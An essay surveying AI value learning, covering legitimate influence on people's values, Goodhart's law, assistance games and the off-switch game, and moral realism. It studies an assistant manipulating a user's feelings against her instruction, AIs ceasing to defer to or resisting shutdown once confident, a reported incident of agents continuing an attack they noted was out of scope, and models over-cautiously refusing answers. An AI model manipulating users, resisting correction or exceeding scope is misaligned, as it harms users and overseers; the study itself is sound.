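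Of the remaining objectives, one lets the AI do anything as long as Nadia's values develop as they would have without it, and another has designers pick one set of values as correct. The last and most cautious lets the AI follow a plan only if the plan scores at least as high as the AI doing nothing under every reward function Nadia could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the AI must choose one that no other passing plan improves on.

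In Nadia's case, doing nothing means ten days of essays, which scores 20 by her starting values. Replacing even one day of essays with clips lowers the score to 19, so the criterion rules it out. If she would instead watch clips for all ten days without the AI, the criterion rules out any attempt to wean her off them, because each day of essays loses 3 points by the values of a hooked Nadia. It favours the status quo in both cases because it rejects any change that is worse by even one set of values she might have. It would still let the AI find her better essays, worth 3 a day by both sets of values, since every version of Nadia who would otherwise have read the ordinary ones would gain. But such improvements are rarer where people's possible values disagree more, and those are the cases in which designers most need guidance.

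Another difficulty remains whichever formula is used. If the essays were evenings of television and the clips were piano practice, which bores Nadia until she can play a tune and is then worth 5, the numbers would be the same, but many people would want the AI to encourage the change. Carroll and colleagues observe that in their own examples, too, a different story can make an influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. The difference between the piano and the clips must therefore lie in something the scores leave out, such as how the change comes about or what kind of life it leads to.

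### What would make an influence legitimate?

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. On her account, an AI can go wrong by causing illegitimate changes in people's values or by preventing legitimate ones. An AI therefore can't avoid the problem simply by leaving people's values alone, and a test of legitimacy can be too strict as well as too lax.

Consent matters when an AI influences someone's values, but it doesn't settle whether the influence is acceptable. If Nadia asks for help with the piano but never for help enjoying clips, consent seems to explain the difference between the two. But Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He agrees to let an AI motivate him. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps urging him on because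 of his original wish. His consent may have justified the AI's initial encouragement, but it is a poor reason to ignore everything he says afterwards. Consent also isn't always necessary, since few people agreed in advance to the friendships that changed what they care about.

His later objections suggest waiting to see whether people endorse the result. Carroll and colleagues challenge that too, with the case of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it soothes them. She ends up eating badly, feels no guilt, and is pleased with the assistant. When she gave the instruction, she would have been horrified by this outcome. Because the assistant's influence produced her later approval, that approval can't show that the influence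 was legitimate.

The common objection that the assistant should have given Alice reasons instead of working on her feelings explains much of what is wrong with manipulation, but an AI can also manipulate people with good reasons. If it knows twenty sound arguments for moving abroad and twenty for staying, it can lead Marta either way by choosing which ones to mention. People also often come to value things without any argument. Someone who joins a choir to please a friend may find after a year that music is central to her life. Kanwal and Tran point to a long tradition, going back to Aristotle, which holds that habit shapes desire and that moral education depends on habit.

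Requiring that people be able to undo the change would at least limit the damage. It would do little for Nadia, though, who could give up clips in a week but no longer wants to. It would also rule out helping an adult learn to read, since nobody can decide to stop understanding the words on a sign.

The remaining condition is openness, which means the AI should tell people when it is trying to influence them. This gives them a chance to refuse, but the influence can still be strong. Suppose one chatbot tells Marta that it wants to persuade her to move abroad, then argues with her every evening for a month and answers each of her doubts. Another hides the same aim and drops an occasional hint. The first could easily change her more, but a rule that required only disclosure would permit it and forbid the second. Some undisclosed influences are also harmless, such as a teacher's enthusiasm.

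So none of these tests defines legitimate influence, but they are more useful as warning signs because the clearest cases of manipulation fail several at once. An AI that secretly exploits a lonely user's weaknesses, against her stated wishes, to create a habit she can't break is clearly manipulative. The piano example passes most of the tests. For cases in between, designers could ask people which kinds of influence they welcome. Nadia might say that she wants an AI to push her towards difficult things and never towards anything that involves scrolling. This meta-preference is unusually practical because she can state it before the influence begins. But an AI could influence this preference too, so designers would have to record it early and be wary of later changes that suit the AI.

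### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape what people want and try to turn some of these concerns into constraints. The AI in their model estimates a person's true experienced well-being and tries to increase it, subject to five conditions:

- Inner coherence: it must not create too much conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person should not wish that things had gone differently in some readily available way.
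- Bounded influence: it may change the person's preferences only so far and so fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

Nadia's ten days of clips would pass some of these. She endorses the result because the final judgment uses the values she has at the end, when clips are worth 50 to her and essays 20. If the clips contain no falsehoods, her beliefs are no less accurate. A requirement of inner coherence might rule out the plan if she still thinks of herself as a serious reader, but the conflict would disappear if the AI weakened that self-image as well.

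Most of the work falls to bounded influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences Nadia is expected to have on day t under the AI's plan and those she would have under some baseline. The condition is that

Σ over t of Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t,

where the designers choose the total budget B and the daily limit δ. If the distance is just the difference in how much she values a day of clips, it is 0 for the first three days and 4 for each of the other seven, or 28 in total. A daily limit of 3 would forbid the plan. It would also forbid the piano lessons, which have the same numbers.

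Kanwal and Tran answer that the baseline should depend on the setting. They suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. A human piano teacher would have changed Nadia's preferences in much the same way, so the distance would be close to 0 and the lessons would pass. The verdict is sensible, but the designers reached it by deciding that piano lessons are education and clips are not. An AI company could reach the opposite verdict about clips by comparing its product with a rival's.

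Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their conditions are not uniquely correct, and that a baseline of non-intervention works badly where a person's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. They leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to choose. They also separate the AI's own actions from the design of the interaction, such as what it displays and how it asks, so that responsibility for a change doesn't fall on the algorithm alone. They would demand more of systems that last longer and influence people more, which seems right, since a spelling checker has little need for a theory of its user's identity.

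Their appeal to true well-being fits poorly with the rest of the theory. True well-being includes both flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences, so if preferences form partly through interaction with the AI, part of well-being does too. Someone would still have to decide whether the pleasure Nadia now gets from clips counts in full, which was the original question. The constraints don't require the assumption of true well-being, because designers could impose them on an AI that pursued a constructed target and defend them as protection against mistakes in the construction.

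### Steering people towards a safe synthesis

Armstrong's idea that an AI might nudge people into accepting their synthesised values would, by design, fail the test of openness. He suggested it only for a synthesis that the designers were confident was safe. The reader who warned that nudging would damage trust suggested instead letting people rebel and change their utility functions. They might learn over time that being capricious didn't serve them well.

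Armstrong's nudging isn't rigging in the sense that he and his co-authors defined a year later, as long as the synthesis is finished before the nudging starts. The AI would be changing the person to fit a fixed target. But if Ana accepts her synthesis after months of subtle persuasion, her acceptance is no longer evidence that the synthesis was any good. And if the designers repeat the synthesis every year to allow for moral growth, the second one will pick up preferences that the AI instilled after the first, which makes the process riggable.

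The reader's objection is also stronger against someone who thinks values are constructed than against someone who believes in true values. The believer in true values can say that Ana is mistaken about what she wants and that the AI is leading her to the truth. If there is no such truth, the AI would only be replacing one acceptable way of resolving her conflicts with another that its designers prefer. Safety might still justify doing this in an emergency, but the designers could hardly say they did it for the sake of what she really wanted.

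### What AI systems already do to people's judgments

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used other Claude models to sort the conversations, so that nobody had to read them. In one category, users handed moral questions to the AI in ways that could distort their value judgments. In typical severe cases, people asked dozens of times whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and the users rarely argued.

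Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. A chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily. Milder risks were more common and varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software.

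These figures describe conversations that could distort someone's judgment. The researchers could not identify any case in the sample where a user's value judgment had actually been distorted. They did find signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, including people who sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The method can detect a distorted judgment only if the user expresses regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might not feel any.

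Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated, those with at least a moderate risk were rated favourably more often than average. Developers who trained a chatbot directly on such ratings might therefore teach it to take over people's judgments. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of model that developers use to score answers in training, it neither encouraged nor discouraged this behaviour much.

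The study also depends on the idea that people have authentic values, which each person must discover. Someone who rejects that idea can still use most of the findings. A woman who asks a chatbot fifty times whether to leave her husband, and accepts its answer each time, is letting it construct her view of the marriage, whether or not she had a true view beforehand. But without authentic values, the researchers would need another standard for calling that view distorted, such as her later regret.

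A different approach is to test how AI systems treat a value that the user states outright. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate 500 requests from imaginary users with very odd values, such as a passion for palindromes, that conflicted with something conventional like money. A model scored well if it helped the user act on the odd value and badly if it steered the user back towards the conventional one. The researchers avoided ordinary moral dilemmas because models might have refused to discuss them.

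The 25 models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 42% on average. Meta's models averaged 56%, xAI's 52% and Anthropic's 25%. But Anthropic's models scored highest for leaving important decisions to the user, at 60%, while xAI's scored 18%. So a model can decline to decide for people and still push them towards ordinary values. Some of that pushing may be good advice, since a friend would also warn someone whose unusual preference was about to lose them a fortune. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as targets. Because the users were imaginary, the benchmark can't show whether the steering would have changed real people's values.

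Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's minds as effectively as content written by people. Sturgeon and colleagues cite work in which conversations with language models reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, a kind of belief that researchers had thought very hard to change.

People can change their opinions without changing their values. Suppose Marta supports a tariff because she wants to protect factory jobs, and a chatbot convinces her that the tariff would destroy more jobs than it saved. She now opposes it but cares about jobs as much as before. Someone who donates after talking to an AI may have cared about the cause for years without ever giving. And someone who stops believing in a conspiracy may still want the same things.

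To find out whether an AI had changed what people value, researchers could correct any false beliefs afterwards and see whether people returned to their old opinions. They could also check whether the change affected choices that the conversation never touched, as it would if Marta began to care less about jobs in general. They would have to follow people for long enough to tell a lasting change from a passing mood. Even these tests might not give a clear answer for people whose views were weak to begin with, because there may have been no earlier value to compare with the new one.

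## How can a value learner fail if there are no true values to miss?

If Marta had no earlier value to compare with her new one, it is hard to say what an AI that influenced her got wrong. A commenter who debated Steiner online went much further, arguing that if no fact settles what people want overall, then no fact settles whether an AI is aligned with them, and there is no alignment problem. The commenter thought there plainly is a problem, and concluded that there must be such a fact.

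In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment is not well defined because it presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values. People can also call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards. Suppose that in 2000 an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and everyone had approved. If transformers later did great harm, anyone judging by results could call that AI misaligned. Courts judge negligence by what people could have known at the time, and Großmann wants misalignment judged the same way, against a target fixed in advance.

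Both arguments are weaker if an AI can fail without there being exactly one way to succeed. Marta thinks a range of weights for freedom and security is reasonable, and no fact determines which weight in that range is correct. But her present job is better than the worse-paid one at every weight in the range. An AI that moved her to the worse-paid job would have failed her, even though nothing determines which country she should live in. In general, an outcome is a definite failure if some available alternative is better on every reasonable interpretation of the person's values. In many cases an AI will neither clearly succeed nor clearly fail, but there can still be clear failures, just as some people are clearly tall even though "tall" has borderline cases.

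The reply depends on what counts as "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account, in which Ana wants to be ill, fits her behaviour as well as any other, and only a normative assumption can rule it out. Designers can meet Großmann's demand by stating such assumptions before they see the results.

### Goodhart's law with a true target

Let V be what someone really wants and U a measure that has gone along with V in the past. Steiner's example is a school that wants its pupils to get a general education and has a 100-question test that tracks how much they know. If the school does whatever raises test scores, it will end up teaching the 100 answers. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways in which U and V come apart, and illustrates them with height as a measure of basketball skill:

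- Regressional: choosing the highest U also selects for whatever else raises U. Height helps, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is much shorter.
- Causal: raising U need not raise V if U doesn't cause it. Someone who wants to be taller won't grow by practising basketball.
- Extremal: the link may break at extreme values. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
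- Adversarial: other people learn what the measure is and exploit it. Aspiring players may lie about their height.

The regressional kind is the hardest to avoid and the least harmful. Suppose U is V plus an error, and both V and the error are normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A plan that scores 10 on U should score only about 5 on V. But the plan with the highest U is still the best choice, as long as the error has the same spread for every plan.

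Strong optimisation can do more damage when U leaves something out. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, discusses a model in which resources are limited and U covers only some of the things that matter. As an AI maximises U, everything that U omits falls to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on it could be used to raise U. For example, suppose a world can have happiness x and beauty y, neither of them below zero, as long as

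2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

and V is x + y. If both start at 3, V is 6. An AI that maximises happiness alone will end with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0, so V falls to 4.25. If both start at 2, however, the same AI raises V from 4 to 4.25.

Neth gives a condition under which maximising U always leaves the world worse than it is now. Something that U omits must be above its minimum today, and every possible world in which it is at its minimum must be worse than today's. This condition requires only a ranking of worlds, which can have gaps, not a unique V. When happiness and beauty both start at 3, the AI makes things worse on any reading that gives beauty more than about 42% of the weight it gives happiness. So people who disagree about the exact weights can still agree that the AI has done harm.

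### Goodhart's law without one

Steiner uses the name Absolute Goodhart for the usual picture, in which a person has true values, V. Value learning looks doomed in this picture because V is an almost impossibly small target, and any learned values, U, will differ from it somewhere. He replaces it with Relative Goodhart, in which there are only different models of a person, each with its own inferred values. Goodhart's law then describes how strong optimisation for one model's values drives them apart from the other models' values. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he says the aim is only to end up inside a "fuzzy blob of values" that an observer could attribute to people.

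The view that values are discovered and the view that they are constructed agree about easy cases. In one experiment, people trying to train a robot to pick up a ball were fooled when it only put its hand between the ball and the camera. Any sensible model of those people implies that they wanted the ball picked up, so it makes no difference here whether they had true values to discover.

In harder cases, the two views lead to different choices. Suppose an AI has ten models of Ana's taste in food. Nine of them give a strange new dish 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000. If exactly one model were true and all were equally likely, the AI should use the average score, 101.8, and serve the dish. Steiner doesn't think one model is true, so he would let the AI give more weight to the low scores, because people don't want a single extreme model to decide for them. A believer in true values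 could also refuse to serve the dish, by doubting any model that gives 1,000 on a ten-point scale. But they would need evidence that the model is wrong, whereas Steiner would need only Ana's wish not to be modelled that way.

Adam Shimi, who had questioned Steiner's case against true values, was less sure that dropping them helps. He read Goodhart's law as showing that proxies fail even in the best case, when there is a right answer for them to track. Without a right answer, the problem may be worse, or at least different. Steiner sees an advantage in dropping true values, because designers can compare models with one another but can't compare a model with an unknown V. Designers can find disagreements between models this way, but not a mistake that all the models share.

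Steiner names three kinds of bad behaviour that don't require a V. An AI may model people in a way they reject, for example by treating Carla's promises to quit smoking as noise. It may also settle conflicts between models in a way people dislike, such as by resolving every close moral question in favour of the answer that leads to more paperclips. Each decision might be defensible on its own, but hardly anyone would accept the pattern. Finally, an AI may push the world into conditions where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner thinks there is nothing to find there except the breakdown of the concept of preferences, which he counts as bad in itself, though someone who believes in V might hope to find an indescribably good world.

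### How could a synthesis be a disaster?

On Armstrong's approach, it is unclear how a synthesis could turn out badly if it is by definition what a person prefers. Yet he wants the synthesis to avoid disasters, as well as to be adequate and not depend much on arbitrary design choices. Including all of a person's preferences gives some protection. Bad extrapolation might combine wishes about autonomy, pain and personal growth into a reason to kill everyone, but a strong preference against killing everyone would pull the synthesis away from that result. Enough other preferences could still outweigh that one, though, because the protection depends on the weights.

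Armstrong keeps some judgments outside the synthesis. For example, people may fear what he calls a siren world, which would look wonderful to anyone inspecting it but be terrible. Armstrong thinks that treating this fear as one more weighted preference risks missing its point. He suggests that designers choose a few such criteria and check the finished synthesis against them, or give someone the power to veto it. A veto should work well against obvious blunders, but it is a poor defence against siren worlds because a judge who can only inspect the result will approve of them.

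Armstrong is also optimistic because he finds it hard to imagine a failure that people would clearly recognise and a smart AI would not. For example, an AI might learn that people prefer to avoid pain, notice that human contact is sometimes painful, and end all meaningful contact. We can see that most people's preferences count against total loneliness, and Armstrong argues that a very intelligent AI could see this too and would therefore avoid it.

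He is probably right about that, but an AI can recognise a failure and go ahead anyway. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope". It added that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, and concluded that they should continue.

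A reader of the agenda asked how the AI's intelligence could help if a separate procedure works out the utility function and gives it to the AI. Armstrong answered that he had in mind an AI that aims at the ideal synthesis and can only approximate it. Such an AI would have a reason to use everything it knows about what people would object to, so it should catch errors of approximation, such as forgetting about loneliness. But it would have no reason to correct an error in the definition of the synthesis. Armstrong's rule for adding up preferences gives no weight to a mother's insistence that her children inherit equal shares. An AI aiming at this synthesis could know that she objected and still divide the money unequally. Armstrong agreed that more research was needed, both on how to make an AI aim at the synthesis and on whether the synthesis captures what people care about.

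### Tests that a constructed target can fail

Designers who accept Großmann's point about hindsight should decide beforehand which results would count as failure. They could start by running several defensible procedures on the same person. The results needn't match in every detail, since small changes of rule were enough to move Ana between the cinema and dancing. It would be a failure if one procedure ranked a career or cancer treatment first and another rated it a disaster. But results can also match because the procedures all miss the same thing. Neth makes this point about training an AI on a set of proxies, all of which may miss something that nobody can measure. If five procedures all use the same interviews with Ana, and no interviewer asks about silence, they may all recommend a life without silence.

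Ana could also judge the result herself. If she understands it, checks the facts and still rejects it a month later, the synthesis has failed. That would be much stronger evidence than the immediate "no" that Armstrong expects from almost everyone. Her approval would be weaker evidence because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, a system can satisfy people by shaping what they come to want. People may also approve of a description of themselves because it is appealing.

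In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested what happens when people can correct such a description. A language model first listed ten qualities that might explain people's choices between films, such as emotional depth, and ten for moral dilemmas, such as respect for tradition. Each participant then made 20 choices, with 449 people choosing between films in one experiment and 450 people responding to dilemmas in the other. After each choice, one group saw three inferences about their preferences and could confirm or remove each one. A second group could change each inference on a five-step scale from wanting to skip something to loving it. A third group saw no inferences.

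For this third group, the researchers compared a model that used the ten named qualities with one that used ten random combinations of features. The named qualities improved predictions of a person's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. For the other groups, the researchers measured what people's corrections added to a model that already used the named qualities. In the last column, which comes from a six-point scale, positive numbers mean people preferred the profile with their corrections.

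| Choices and type of correction | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the corrected profile |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, five-step scale | +2.6 | +1.37 |

In a study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people who confirmed or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the corrected profile and rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate, although the corrections did not improve the predictions. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers calculated predictive accuracy afterwards, with different settings from those used for the profiles people saw. Still, it suggests that people can endorse a profile for reasons unrelated to how well it predicts them.

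This doesn't show that the corrections were wrong. A man who keeps choosing action films may remove the inference that he loves them. He may do this because he doesn't know himself very well, or because he wishes he watched something better and wants the program to help. In the second case, his correction is a meta-preference, and Armstrong's synthesis should take it into account even if it makes the predictions worse. Designers could find out which it is by acting on the correction for a few weeks and seeing whether he still stands by it.

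Another test is to reword the questions. Suppose Ana's synthesis favours a gamble when an interviewer counts deaths, and a certain outcome when the interviewer counts survivors. The procedure has then recorded an effect of the wording as one of her values. But a program could pass this test by restating every question in terms of survivors before asking it. Its results would be consistent only because its designers had chosen the wording for her. A program that concluded that everybody wants money above all else would be even more stable, because its conclusion would not depend on anyone's answers.

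A value learner should also be cautious in unfamiliar cases and wherever a person's preferences give no answer. It fails if it fills the gap without telling anyone. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) found that four language models did this when asked about incomplete preferences. Suppose Ana ranks cake first, then fruit, then cheese, then nuts. Her ranking doesn't settle whether she would rather have cake and nuts or fruit and cheese. On questions like this, all four models almost always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained twenty. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

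An AI can also seem cautious without being any better at recognising gaps. Some questions required a model to follow a chain of comparisons to find out whether a person preferred one item to another. GPT-5.2 and an open model, OSS-120B, often stopped too early and declared that the items could not be compared, so they did well only when there was no answer. Hosseini and colleagues also offered "not enough information" as a possible answer. This helped Gemini 2.5 Pro notice gaps, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer even when the ranking settled the question. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. A fair test of caution would still have to include questions that have answers, because otherwise a model could pass by never giving an answer.

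Outside a test, too much caution can be harmful. Neth considers letting an AI optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping it and looking for a better proxy. This would prevent a long decline only if someone notices the decline in time and identifies its cause. An AI could instead avoid any situation in which its models of people disagree. But as one reader of Steiner's posts pointed out, sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because new technology makes the future different from the past. An AI might have to decide whether to run the copy of Ben while its models of Ana disagree about whether the copy is Ben. On some of those models, leaving the copy switched off means leaving Ben dead when the AI could have brought him back.

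## What is gained and lost by not assuming true values?

When an AI's models of Ana conflict about the copy of Ben, it could ask her. If Ana has true values, her answer matters because she knows what she values and the AI doesn't. Designers who drop the assumption of true values need another reason for the AI to listen to her. They also give up the hope that a capable AI could discover what is morally right and help people correct their errors.

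### Deferring to someone who knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the first idea into a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The reward depends on a quantity θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Both receive the same reward, so the robot does well only if the human does. If the human wants coffee, a robot in an assistance game would try to get coffee for the human, whereas a robot that copied the human's reward function would try to get coffee for itself.

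The human also has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so working alone she would make two paperclips. But the robot might then conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, because this shows the robot that she values them almost equally.

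Early assistance games had about ten possible rewards or fewer, and goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small game of this kind to ask when an AI would let someone switch it off. Suppose an AI is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to Ana. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. Acting at once is worth

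½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

on average, and switching itself off is also worth 0. If Ana knows which kind of action it is, she will allow the good one and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The AI therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even without a separate rule about accepting shutdown. It has this reason only because Ana's decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

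The AI's reason to wait gets weaker as the AI becomes more confident or Ana becomes less reliable. Let p be the AI's probability that the action is good, and q the chance that Ana judges it correctly. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1), and waiting is worth 10(p + q − 1). When p is at least one half, waiting is better only if q is greater than p.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if Ana is always right | Wait, if Ana is right 80% of the time |
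|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Sometimes an AI system should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

### When the doubt runs out

An AI can learn what Ana wants by watching her as well as by obeying her. Once it has learned all it can, its confidence in its own estimate of what she wants may exceed the reliability of her instructions, and it will then stop deferring to her. It may resist being switched off even before then if it expects to learn more by staying on. Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference.

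Defenders reply that an AI that has learned the true reward should sometimes overrule people, just as loving parents don't do whatever a child demands in a tantrum. They also expect such an AI to take its time. For an AI with a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them on one question about human values would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of everything it did afterwards.

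This reply assumes that the true reward is among the possibilities the AI started with. If it isn't, the AI may become certain of a wrong one and treat Ana's protests as a bias. Uncertainty about the reward can make an AI cautious while it learns, but designers still have to get the learning rule right.

If the reward is constructed, the AI can still be unsure how Ana would answer questions that nobody has asked her, or what the synthesis would produce from millions of answers, much as a person can be unsure of the result of a long sum. Either doubt is enough for the off-switch calculation to apply. If the synthesis would score an action either +10 or −10, and Ana's decision is a good guide to which, waiting for her decision is worth up to 5. The AI therefore has a reason to defer even if there is no true reward, as long as the synthesis has a definite result that the AI doesn't yet know.

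But Ana is probably a worse guide to her synthesis than the human in an assistance game is to θ, because that human knows θ from the start, while Ana has never seen her synthesis and couldn't calculate it in her head. Once the AI can compute the synthesis, her opinion adds no information about the score, so the constructed version has the same problem as the hidden-reward version. In both, the AI may still have a reason to defer if Ana knows something about the world that it doesn't, such as that Ben is allergic to the cake it is about to order.

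A synthesis may also leave open a question that no further knowledge can settle, such as how Marta should weigh freedom against security. This doesn't give the AI a reason to defer to her, because she has no missing fact to supply. An AI committed to serving the whole range of reasonable weights might even hinder her from deciding, because once she decided, her values would no longer match its goal. Designers could let her decisions narrow the range, but they would then have to stop the AI from steering those decisions.

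Spizzirri objects that an assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function someone has, but not about whether they have one. That is true of the standard game. Designers could add the possibility that Marta has no complete ranking, but they would then have to specify what the AI should do in that case, and the theory of a hidden reward includes no rule for that.

The two approaches differ more over what Ana's refusal means once the AI is certain. If the AI knows her true reward, her refusal is a mistake, and overruling her serves her values. If the reward is constructed, the AI knows only what a set of rules produces, and her refusal may be a good reason to change the rules. Designers could therefore count an action as good for Ana only if she accepts it after hearing what it would do. An AI with this goal would need her agreement even if it were certain about everything else,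 but it would also have a reason to talk her into agreeing. If designers instead used the answer she would have given without the AI's influence, the AI might predict that answer without ever asking her.

Ana may also care about being asked. Suppose being asked is worth 2 to her, and the AI is certain that an action is worth 10. If she makes the right decision with probability q, asking is worth 10q + 2, which is more than 10 when q is above 80%. A model that assumes a hidden true reward could include the same preference. In either model, the AI would stop asking if it thought she was wrong often enough, so designers who want it to always accept shutdown would have to require that separately.

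Assistance games also leave out much of what happens to values that are still forming. In the original version, θ never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before the game begins. The assistant therefore can't change what the person will want, so the model can't represent an AI that gets Nadia hooked on video clips.

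### The realist's case

Moral realists have a different complaint, that constructed values can be morally wrong. Armstrong concedes that if a person is "bigoted or selfish", the synthesised utility function "will be bigoted or selfish" too. Suppose designers in 1800 had built an AI to serve a slave owner's synthesised values. It would have corrected his false beliefs about the people he enslaved, which might have changed what he wanted. But if he knew the facts and put his own comfort first, the AI would have helped him keep slavery going, perhaps long after people like him would otherwise have changed their minds. Learning his hidden true reward would have been no better, since that reward might have been just as selfish.

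Moral realists, who believe that true values exist, can hope that an AI would correct their moral errors. Other approaches to value learning offer less hope of this. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, draws an analogy with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove the same theorem reach the same result. If moral truths are like that, she thinks there is a decent chance that humans and AI would come to agree about them. An AI might then correct errors that everyone alive shares, including ones that nobody yet suspects.

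But people can often check a proof they couldn't have found, and they have no comparable way to check a surprising moral claim. If an AI announced that nobody should care more about their own children than about strangers, people couldn't easily tell whether it had made a discovery or a mistake. Spizzirri adds that realists disagree radically about what the moral facts are. Sekatskaya points out that recognising an obligation is different from acting on it, since people often break moral rules they accept. And an AI that did act on the moral facts might conclude that it had a duty to disobey its designers. A realist could welcome its disobedience if the AI were right, but everyone would be relying on its moral judgment.

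Armstrong replies to realists that their theories give no effective method for discovering the correct utility function, and he thinks it would be very dangerous to treat the task as discovery without one. Dale and Saad point out that a view of morality isn't false just because it would make alignment intractable. Armstrong can accept this, since his argument is about what designers should build. But ignorance of the moral truth is also a reason not to make a substitute permanent, so the realist's objection is strongest against a synthesis that nobody can revise.

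Armstrong also claims that realism and anti-realism are almost identical in practice at first, once designers take meta-preferences into account. Realists would usually doubt a moral theory that reached certain conclusions, such as that torture for fun is fine. Anti-realists usually want to simplify and organise their moral intuitions instead of keeping every one. Both would start from people's judgments, correct factual errors and look for principles that fit. A realist could use the synthesis as a first estimate of the moral truth.

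This seems right for ordinary cases, but the two views can disagree after long reflection. Suppose such reflection leads to the conclusion about children. A realist has to consider that it might be true even if everyone hates it. Someone who constructs Beth's values can reject it on her behalf, unless she has a meta-preference for following arguments that far. Realists also have a reason to keep looking for moral errors when everyone is satisfied, whereas if there are no moral facts, the search continues only if somebody wants it to.

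Designers can reduce the risk of locking in errors without settling the dispute. Armstrong suggests removing people's wishes for others to do badly before combining different people's utility functions. He also mentions adding rules such as human rights. In the slave-owning town, the first measure would have removed spite but not selfishness. Counting the enslaved people's preferences equally would have done far more, but the designers would have had to decide that those people counted.

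### Arguments that could change an AI's values

Suppose you learn that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, people have similar reason to doubt their values, because natural selection favoured whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was morally correct. Philosophers disagree about whether these arguments work, but Dale and Saad worry that an AI might find them convincing either way and change its values.

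Dale and Saad don't find an easy way to prevent this. If an AI first meets such arguments after training, its values may shift when people already depend on it. Developers could try to remove the premises from its training data, but these are scattered across many texts, and an AI that noticed the gap might infer that somebody was hiding a good reason for it to change. Developers could instead train it to accept only sound debunking arguments, but it might apply the lesson too widely. After learning to reject favouritism towards one's own species as a relic of tribal loyalty, it might also reject people's devotion to friends and family. Dale and Saad would rather an AI changed its values too little than too much, since people can correct too much caution later but may not survive a drastic change.

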